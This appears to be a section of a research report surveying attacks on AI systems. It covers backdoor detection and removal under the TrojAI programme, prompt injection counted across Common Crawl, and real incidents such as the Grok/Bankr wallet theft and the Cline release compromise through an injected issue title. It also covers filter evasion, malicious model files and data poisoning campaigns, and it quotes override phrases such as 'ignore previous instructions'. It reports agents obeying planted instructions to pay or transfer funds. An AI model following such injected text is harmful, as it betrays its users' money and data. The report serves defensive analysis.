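The main score in later rounds was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Weight analysis

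Researchers use weight analysis to look for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. They start with a collection of models, each known to be either clean or backdoored. For each model, they calculate statistics such as the largest weight in each layer and how widely the weights vary. They then train an ordinary classifier to learn which statistics go with backdoors. To check a new model, they calculate the same statistics and give them to the classifier.

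A method from the University of California, San Diego, checks a model for backdoors by adding up the weights leading to each label in its last layer and looking for an outlier. If a trigger makes the model label any picture "speed limit", the model has to link that label to a much wider range of visual features than the others. The weights leading to that label therefore tend to have an unusually large sum.

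*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a simple linear classifier directly to the weights. The order of the units in a neural network is arbitrary, so two networks can do exactly the same calculation even if the 500th weight in one does not correspond to the 500th in the other. Sorting the weights by value avoids this problem. For one group of road-sign models trained from scratch, Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For another group, which developers had adapted from existing models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81, probably because the original positions had contained useful information.

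Weight analysis is fast. In six of seven rounds, one team's software checked all the models in under an hour. But the method needs known examples that resemble the suspect model, and it becomes less reliable as models grow because a small change is harder to find in a large network.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the steps are:

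1. Choose a label that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
2. Take clean pictures of other signs and add the same small patch to each.
3. Calculate how to change the patch's pixels so that the model moves towards the chosen label, and repeat this many times while keeping the patch small.
4. Do the same for the other labels.

If a small patch makes a model give almost every picture the same label, the model probably has a backdoor, and the patch may resemble the real trigger. An inspector can examine the patch, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that a backdoor exists.

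Existing backdoor scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model for models that locate several objects in a scene, but the TrojAI limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the search time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

Triggers are harder to find in text because words can't be changed by small amounts. The same team's PICCOLO method replaces an unknown trigger word with an adjustable mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then identifies the words that end up with the most weight. For large language models, the team searched for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to continue that sentence with unusual confidence once it has the first token. The BAIT scanner therefore tries each possible first token and measures how confidently the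 model continues.

The final report gives results for both methods in several rounds:

| Test models | Date | AUC, weight analysis | AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Road-sign recognition | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detection of botnet traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds show how much a good score can depend on the test. The linear method scored 0.96 in the 2022 round, which used one dataset and two model designs, making it easier to learn what a backdoored model looked like. In the more varied 2023 round, the method did little better than guessing. An agency checking an unfamiliar model faces conditions more like those of the 2023 round.

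Reese and colleagues conclude that methods carry over poorly between kinds of AI, and that moving from images to language took the teams a lot of work. But one detector for game-playing agents still had an AUC of 0.98 when the testers changed the game's layout. In the two rounds where the testers compared them, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, which is a practical reason for a government to fund several teams.

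### Language models and removal

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the language models of the April 2024 round. Yet Reese and colleagues call such models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete. The test was much easier than the real problem because each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. It also used only 12 models, so a detector that misjudged one model in ten would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time.

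The testers then tried the four best detectors on backdoors that worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely and at worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker could still benefit from these less reliable backdoors if many people used the model. Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase. A detector then has no single phrase to reconstruct and cannot feasibly search every possible topic.

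Removing a backdoor is also unsolved. TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's normal performance kept).

If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best method for road-sign models scored above 0.9. On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and the planted attacks still worked about two-thirds of the time after repair.

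Even the score of 0.52 overstates how well the repair worked, because clean models are scored only on how much of their performance survives. A tool that did nothing would get full marks on every clean model in the test. NIST's own example software scored 0.45. Repair methods can reduce the danger, but according to the final report a defender cannot be certain that a model is clean.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

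The detectors also flagged clean models. Some of these may have had "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data. For example, a model that classifies aerial photographs may learn that a football pitch usually means a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it, without tampering with the model. That would be evasion by this report's definitions, but a detector can flag the weakness as a backdoor.

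Testers at Johns Hopkins University looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs. This training may therefore make a clean model look backdoored, although the testers did not establish that it caused the misjudgements.

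They also designed patches to fool the road-sign models from 2022. After excluding patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, they found that no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. In this round, at least, the models had natural weaknesses, but these were less reliable than the planted backdoors.

False alarms matter much more outside the laboratory, where backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of all models have a backdoor, as in TrojAI's tests, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, about one alarm in 560 is correct. Someone would have to investigate the false alarms too, and natural trojans could make some of them look convincing.

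### The search of public repositories

*CatchBackdoor* (2021), an academic study, scanned 200 publicly available models that estimate a person's age or gender. Three stood out as likely to have a backdoor under each of the three detection methods. The scan could not establish whether someone had planted these backdoors or they had arisen naturally, so it is not evidence of an attack.

The result of TrojAI's search is more important for policy. Reese and colleagues report that tests on models from public repositories "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date", and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The programme's own staff and contractors wrote this, and they had strong reason to publicise any real case they found.

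The result rules out only coordinated attacks that the detectors could recognise, so it does not show that public models are free of backdoors. An isolated backdoor might have been mistaken for a natural weakness. The passage does not give the number of models tested, the detectors used or the number of false alarms. The search is probably most informative about small models with simple triggers, where the detectors work best, and least informative about large language models. The proofs discussed earlier show that some backdoors could in principle escape any efficient test.

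### The argument for vigilance

The final report nevertheless has a section headed "The Threat is Real and Strategic". It argues that researchers have shown many ways to plant backdoors, that AI is spreading into critical systems, and that attackers' incentives to use backdoors "will only increase over time". According to IARPA, the programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, had already called such attacks "an increasingly realistic threat" in 2024.

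The first two points are well supported, but they do not establish the third. Wider use of AI gives criminals and spies more reason to attack AI systems, but not necessarily with backdoors. An attacker who can hide ordinary malicious code in a shared model file, as some already have, doesn't need a trigger. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the final report's examples of insider threats are mostly thefts of code and trade secrets. The use of AI also grew enormously between 2019 and January 2026, with no known case of a hidden trigger in the wild.

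A foreign intelligence service may have planted a backdoor and be saving it for a war. Such a backdoor would be valuable because it was secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against this possibility. A government can reasonably prepare for a dormant backdoor, but it should not treat the lack of known cases as a sign that one exists.

Defences take a long time to develop, which is a better argument for funding the research early. After several years of work, TrojAI had good detectors for some small models but no dependable way to clean a language model. If IARPA had waited for the first serious attack, it would have had even less to offer the victims. This argument justifies research more clearly than it justifies checking every model for backdoors, since the false alarms would be expensive. The final report's recommendation to check where a model came from is easier to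 defend, because it also helps against ordinary malware.

### GARD and what the programmes left behind

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started a similar programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in the same year. GARD dealt mainly with altered inputs, whereas TrojAI dealt with altered models. DARPA (2019) wanted to "get ahead of this acute safety challenge" and used the altered stop sign as its example. Like IARPA, it was responding to research demonstrations rather than a series of real attacks.

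According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the programme aimed for defences against broad categories of attack. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools. Turek, a DARPA official, described its defences as "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences but does not guarantee that they work. In experiments published in 2026, image classifiers were still easy to fool.

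GARD's most useful legacy may be its public testing tools. Armory lets researchers run a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and GARD helped develop further (DARPA, 2021). GARD researchers also released APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches, and a set of deliberately simple defences that people can use to practise finding flaws.

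TrojAI left a large collection of models whose backdoors are known, which is hard to obtain any other way. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page also offers models that the testers did not use, and Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of them. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* credits TrojAI with more than 150 academic publications. It also says that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which was not part of the programme, used the datasets to develop defences. Peraton was one of the contractors, and its account is more favourable than the final report, according to which IARPA had hoped to involve outside researchers more than it did.

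Neither DARPA's page on GARD nor IARPA's 2024 article gives a budget. Intel, which led one GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called its part a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort, so the whole programme must have cost more. TrojAI's final report describes the official test machine, which had six graphics processors and later four newer ones. That is modest equipment for a national programme, but its cost excludes the research teams and the training of nearly 50,000 models.

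## Attacks observed on systems in use

Real attackers use some of these methods, nearly always in simple forms. Website owners and scammers have hidden instructions for AI on thousands of web pages. In 2026, prompt injection led to a six-figure theft of cryptocurrency and a tampered release of a popular coding tool. Phishers have used simple tricks against automated filters for decades. Data poisoning is harder to find, and several well-known cases that people call poisoning were something else.

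### Counting hidden instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the best estimate of how common prompt injection is on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The researchers started with phrases that earlier work had linked to prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and substituted synonyms to produce 3,963 variants. A program searched for all of them at once and found 27,860 matches, many of them harmless because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

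Two reviewers therefore checked the matches by hand. They grouped those with the same wording and surroundings so one decision could cover many copies, opened typical pages in a browser, and read the remaining doubtful cases one by one. A match counted only if its author meant it as an instruction to an AI system. The researchers made an exception for HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. They accepted every match there because such phrases have no ordinary use in headers.

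After the checks, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about one in 87,000. The number of hosts is often the better measure, because an owner who adds one line to a site's template can affect hundreds of pages at once. In the researchers' wider collection, a single request to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

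Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by users, on 127 pages, or about one page in ten million. The search therefore found very little of what warnings about prompt injection often describe, which is a stranger planting text on a trusted site. An injection by a site's owner can still be malicious, because some site owners are scammers.

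These figures are minimums because the search would have missed instructions in images, in most languages other than English or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl also contains little from social media or from pages that require a login, and nothing from private email. A careful attacker can show the hidden text only to AI agents and send a harmless page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl.

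### What the instructions were for

To study what the injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They searched these services only for suspicious pages, so the additions can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The combined collection had 15,387 injections, some with more than one aim.

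| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only positive reviews |
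| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Most of the injections in the collection come from a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software copies their pages. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but almost all the disruptive injections were instructions to produce nonsense. Only 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database, and attempts to steal information made up less than 0.1% of the collection.

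About 87% of the injections were hidden from human readers, often in headers or in text that matched the background colour. Hidden text is not a reliable sign of crime, because site owners who only want to keep scrapers away use it too. Many of the injections were also old. Of the Common Crawl pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

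### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 different injections from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every reply.

Small models that received the page as plain text did worst, following the injected instruction in 8% of trials. The two commercial models with private weights complied in only five of 800 trials (0.6%) across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the page's code, and with it the clues that someone had hidden the instruction.

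Models complied with the injection less often when they received the server's complete response. However, the model failed in about a quarter of those trials, usually because the page was too long for it, so the lower rate doesn't show that models resisted the injection. In six trials, a model recognised the injection and still complied.

Together, the two measurements give a rough estimate of the risk to someone who browses at random. If eight pages in a million contain an injection and a model obeys 0.6% of them, an assistant would obey about one injection for every 20 million pages it read. At the 8% rate, it would obey about one for every 1.6 million pages. Most of those injections would only spoil a summary.

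Attackers can make people more likely to encounter a page, though, by pushing it up the search results for a question they expect people to ask. The experiment also tested only summaries. An agent that can spend money or run programs may be easier or harder to fool, and the consequences of fooling it are much worse.

### Signs of criminal interest

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl. Its staff searched for typical phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people review the results. They found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

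The scan also found some attempts to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. One apparent attempt at data theft was a website author's experiment. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so they could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure supports Google's view that interest is growing, but we can't calculate a rate from it.

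Security companies have found more serious attempts. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review but knows of no confirmed success against a working review system, so the case is good evidence only of the scammer's intent.

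Unit 42 also lists attempts to promote a phishing site, destroy data and trigger payments. It ranks severity by what the attacker wanted, partly because defenders rarely see which attacks succeed. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a case ranked "critical" may have harmed nobody. The company also sells protection against these attacks.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two scams found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a page posed as software documentation and told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The money would have gone to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the page as genuine.

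Zscaler tested both pages on its own agent with 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them. Two other models rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Mascellino mentions no victims. A spending limit of zero would have protected an agent from the first scam, whichever model it used.

A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Such tools could make attacks more common, but their existence is little evidence of how many attacks succeed.

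### Two attacks that worked

A theft in May 2026 is the clearest case of prompt injection with a measurable loss. It involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

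The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token that unlocked transfers, then posted a coded message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English and tagged Bankr's bot in the reply. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

The tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time, according to BeInCrypto. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the funds came back, which would leave roughly $35,000 missing. A group representing holders of the token says the attacker offered to return the money only after the group had identified them.

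Some details are uncertain because the attacker deleted the message. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says that its reporters could not examine the original and relied on other posts for the Morse code. The transfer and Bankr's explanation are better supported.

The attacker did not need an optimisation algorithm or any knowledge of Grok's weights. The main weakness was that Bankr accepted anything Grok posted as a payment order. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers lost that safeguard when they rewrote the software and have since restored it. Better training might have made Grok harder to trick, but an ordinary rule in Bankr's software would have stopped the theft.

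The other attack, in February 2026, affected Cline, an AI tool for programmers. Its developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports submitted on the website GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent had permission to run commands and change files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have the agent carry them out.

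On 17 February someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline that silently installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises a security company's blog post.

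A researcher, Adnan Khan, had published the weakness eight days earlier after getting no response from Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a GitHub report with an injected title. The sequence suggests that the attacker may have copied Khan's method. If so, the method went from a researcher's demonstration to a real attack in about a week.

The harm is harder to measure than in the Grok case, because OpenClaw is a real product rather than malware and the 4,000 downloads may have reached fewer than 4,000 computers. But the attacker could have installed something much worse. The attacker used prompt injection only to gain access, and the rest was an ordinary attack on the software supply chain.

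In March 2025, NIST's taxonomy illustrated indirect prompt injection mainly with researchers' demonstrations. By mid-2026, real attackers had used injected text to steal money and probably to take over a software release. These two cases don't show how often such attacks happen.

### Why successful attacks may go unseen

Both attacks left public traces. The stolen tokens moved on a blockchain that anyone can inspect, and the altered version of Cline was in a public software library. But if a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward a contract to a competitor, the assistant may still produce a good summary, and the victim has no reason to look further. The known attacks are therefore probably not representative of the successful ones.

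People can easily overlook an injection, as a case from December 2026 shows. A developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool noticed that some ordinary queries returned a long block of English text instead of an answer. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the text contained commands for the user's AI agent to send back the computer's login name and network address, and the agent's task and instructions.

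Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, which it described as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The company's motive may have been defensive, but it used the same method as a thief by putting instructions in material that an agent was reading for someone else.

The developer did not supply the information, and there is no sign that any other user's agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. An agent that complied might have reported only that the query had failed, and its user would probably have tried again without reading the 7,000-character error message.

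None of the web measurements show what happens on users' machines. Page scans count attempts, and laboratory tests estimate how often a model follows injected instructions. The companies that run the agents could search their logs for successful injections. Until they publish those figures, outsiders have only a minimum count of attempts and almost no information about how many succeed.

### How spammers and phishers evade filters

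Evasion has been documented for longer, because attackers have always had a financial motive to get past filters for spam, phishing and malware. Apruzzese and colleagues studied several such systems. Their evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, but it is still the most detailed account of what attackers do when a commercial model blocks them.

According to one case study, Facebook blocks spam with several layers of defence. The first checks whether a script is operating the account, and the second checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly. Only the last layer examines the content, for instance with a neural network that detects nudity.

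Academic papers usually attack a model like the one in the last layer. A spammer could calculate the perfect alteration to an image and still fail because Facebook had already blocked the account. The layers also make the alteration harder to calculate, because a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. Black-box attacks rely on many queries with consistent answers, and the first layer is meant to stop rapid, automated queries.

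The second case study is the phishing investigation described earlier. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain. Two researchers went through about half of those, stopped when they had 100 pages that could be adversarial examples, and classified the tricks each page used, which were sometimes several.

| Trick | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
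| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped an image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Other phishers put misspelled words, such as "Passwrd", on the login form. A person with basic image-editing software could do all of this, and phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

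The researchers think it unlikely that the attackers calculated these changes, but say they can't be certain, since only the attackers know. The study shows that simple tricks are common among pages the detector was uncertain about. Calculated attacks aim to make the detector confidently wrong, and the study would have missed any that succeeded because it sampled only uncertain cases.

Most attackers may need only simple tricks. In a 2021 competition, security companies gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to get each one past seven detectors without changing how the page looked. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but instead relied on their knowledge of how web pages work and needed only 320. One person achieved the first perfect score, 12 days into the contest.

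The competition shows that skilled people can beat such detectors, but it is not evidence that criminals often do so. The number of queries is a misleading measure of effort. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries but used a program for most of the work, while the winners spent much more of their own time on each attempt.

The effort an attack requires explains much of the attackers' behaviour. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the optimisation behind an adversarial example takes far less effort than building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. He also asked why defenders should prioritise this method when so many others already evade detection.

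Researchers have rarely studied the areas with the most real attackers. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% ran their tests on images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

Language models may change this balance. Attacking the model in an older filter usually took technical skill, so working around it was easier. The attacker who used a page to tell an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement was also attempting evasion, but needed only a few sentences of English. If companies replace older filters with language models, attacking the model directly may become the simplest method.

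### Malicious code in shared model files

Attackers have uploaded harmful model files to public sites, but most of the known cases rely on code hidden in the file rather than on data poisoning. Some common file formats for models can contain program code as well as weights. In Python's "pickle" format, for example, the code runs as soon as someone loads the file, so the attack can work even if the model's training data and behaviour are normal and the victim never uses the model.

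In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. At least one opened a connection through which an outsider could control the user's computer. JFrog thought that security researchers might have uploaded some of the models, so the number of criminal uploads is uncertain.

A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models that the site's scanner had missed. The attackers had compressed the files in an unexpected format and placed the harmful code near the beginning, where it ran before the file produced an error. This trick was also simple, and it evaded a conventional scanner without having to deceive a model.

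These scans look for suspicious code, so they would miss a backdoor in the weights. TrojAI searched public repositories for such backdoors and found no coordinated attack. Harmful code is therefore the better-documented danger for someone who downloads a model today, and file formats that store only weights remove most of that danger.

### Artists and activists who spoil data

People who object to AI companies' use of their work are the most open about poisoning. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on enough such pictures learns, for example, that a dog looks like a cat. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024.

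Downloads of Nightshade do not show how many altered pictures developers collected, or whether any commercial model became worse. Developers also have countermeasures, such as LightShed, which a team that included researchers from Cambridge and Darmstadt presented in 2025. In tests, it recognised Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them. An artist cannot update pictures that a company has already copied, so a countermeasure developed later may still work on them.

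In January 2026 anonymous organisers started a campaign called Poison Fountain. They asked website owners to link to a supply of faulty material, including computer code with subtle errors, in the hope that AI companies would collect it for training. According to The Register, a technology news site, some of the organisers said they worked in the AI industry, and the campaign drew on Anthropic's research into poisoning.

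Poison Fountain is a real attempt by people with a motive, not a laboratory demonstration. But the result with 250 documents does not show that it will work, because every poisoned document in that experiment trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Unrelated programming mistakes have no common trigger, and a developer will also have a vast amount of correct code. Measuring the campaign's effect would require knowing how much of the material survived filtering, which only the developers can find out.

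A successful attack would also be hard to recognise. If a model writes a faulty program, the cause could be Poison Fountain, an honest mistake on a programming forum or a weakness unrelated to the data. Outsiders can count the participating websites, but they can't trace an error to those sites without access to the training data.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted few human readers, so some researchers suspect the articles are meant for search engines and AI systems.

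In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of 450 replies. Five months later Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in only 5% of 416 replies.

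The questions account for much of the difference. NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two-thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. If a chatbot repeated a false claim in 10% of replies to neutral questions, 30% of replies to leading ones and 60% of replies to malicious requests, the average would be 33%, but someone asking in good faith would see the falsehood only 10% of the time.

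The audits also covered different chatbots, subjects and dates, so the two percentages don't measure a change over time. Their results were closer for links to the Pravda network, which appeared in 56 of NewsGuard's 450 replies (12%) and in 8% of the replies in the academic audit. In most of the academic audit's replies with such links, the chatbot warned that the source was unverified or disputed.

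Alyukov and colleagues found that the links were concentrated in replies about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and they found little evidence of successful manipulation. NewsGuard's test still helps in judging how a chatbot responds to someone who wants propaganda, but the academic study's figure is a better guide to what an ordinary user would see.

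Neither audit shows that the network poisoned a model. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a link to a recent Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search. In that case its training data may be unaffected, and the company can fix the problem by excluding the sites from searches. To test for poisoning, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles, which only its developer could easily do for a commercial model.

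## Incident records and official threat assessments

Several organisations collect reports of AI going wrong. Many entries are accidents, scams carried out with AI or tests by researchers, so the size of these collections is weak evidence that attacks on AI are common, although people sometimes cite it as such. Official threat assessments need similar care, because they cover criminals using AI much more than criminals attacking it.

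### What the collections count

| Collection | Who reports | What counts as an entry |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE and outside contributors | An attack on an AI system, by researchers or by criminals |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to review by editors | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI |
| OECD incident monitor | Software that scans news stories | An event in which AI caused harm or could have |
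| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | Manufacturers and security researchers | A flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has used it |

ATLAS is the most useful of the four for counting attacks, because MITRE labels each case study as an exercise or an incident. In spring 2025, about ten of its 33 case studies were incidents. In roughly half of those ten, someone tried to change what a model learned or how it judged an input, as with Tay, VirusTotal and the wigs used against ID.me. The rest were mostly ordinary security failures, such as stolen passwords for AI services. MITRE has added more cases since then.

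One of the exercises was PoisonGPT, in which the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model in 2023 so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise worked normally. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the real developer. The exercise showed how someone could spread a doctored model, but it involved no criminal and no known victim.

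The incidents in ATLAS include a tax fraud in Shanghai. The fraudsters bought photographs of other people's faces, turned them into moving videos and fed these to the identity check in place of the phone's camera picture. They then issued fake invoices through the tax system. The fraud adds one to the ATLAS total, the same as a case that is not evidence of crime.

The AI Incident Database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Its editors organise it around harm, so the total is not a count of attacks. One entry concerns Tessa, a chatbot run by a US charity for people with eating disorders. Ireland's national cyber security agency, NCSC-IE, reports in its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) that the charity suspended Tessa in 2023 because it gave harmful dieting advice after a move to generative AI. The agency blames poor testing, and nobody had attacked the chatbot. Many other entries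 are scams with faked voices or videos, in which the AI did what the criminals wanted.

The OECD's monitor depends on press coverage, so it misses any attack that journalists don't hear about. The Irish agency cites the monitor for a case in which a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. This was a deliberate prompt injection, but the student acted out of curiosity rather than criminal intent, and the agency mentions no loss. The agency also dates the case to 2022, although Microsoft only launched Bing Chat in February 2023.

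CVE, the standard public register of software flaws, gives each flaw a number that defenders everywhere can use. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed indirect prompt injection by email, received a CVE number in 2025. If Copilot retrieved an attacker's message while answering an employee's question, it could send private information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected. NCSC-IE nevertheless describes EchoLeak as an "attack", which a reader could easily take to mean a real theft.

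CVE numbers suit flaws that a manufacturer can fix in a particular product. The evasion of Proofpoint's email filter has one, but the tendency of image classifiers to misread altered pictures does not, because it isn't a fault in any one company's software. The number of CVE entries about AI therefore doesn't measure how many models are vulnerable or how many attackers have tried to exploit them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have used. In May 2025 it added one in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but this was an ordinary software flaw that let outsiders run code on a server.

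CVE depends on US government funding, which nearly lapsed in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write CISA's role in CVE into law through the 2027 defence bill.

Adding the collections together would overstate the problem because they overlap. The 2016 Tay incident, for example, appears in ATLAS, the AI Incident Database, and the British and Irish risk assessments.

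### What national agencies report

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email is attacking a person with AI, which is different from attacking the AI itself, for example by hiding instructions in an email so that a chatbot leaks a file. The two kinds of attack require different defences, and evidence that the first is common does not show whether the second is.

Most of *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is about attackers using AI, for instance to find and exploit software flaws faster. In a shorter part, the agency warns that AI connected to company systems gives attackers another way in, and names prompt injection and supply chain attacks as methods that already work. The agency judges what attackers can do and will probably do, but does not say how often they have done it.

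The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, based its *Threat Landscape 2025* on almost 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. The report's best-known figure on AI is that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. This figure covers attacks made with AI, mostly against people. ENISA also warns about attacks on the AI supply chain but gives no comparable figure for them.

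France and Germany have mainly published advice. In February 2025 the French agency ANSSI, with foreign partners, issued a risk analysis that describes poisoning, evasion and the extraction of data from models. In August 2025 ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, published design principles for systems built on language models. Both explain how to limit the damage from an attack, but neither measures how many attacks have taken place.

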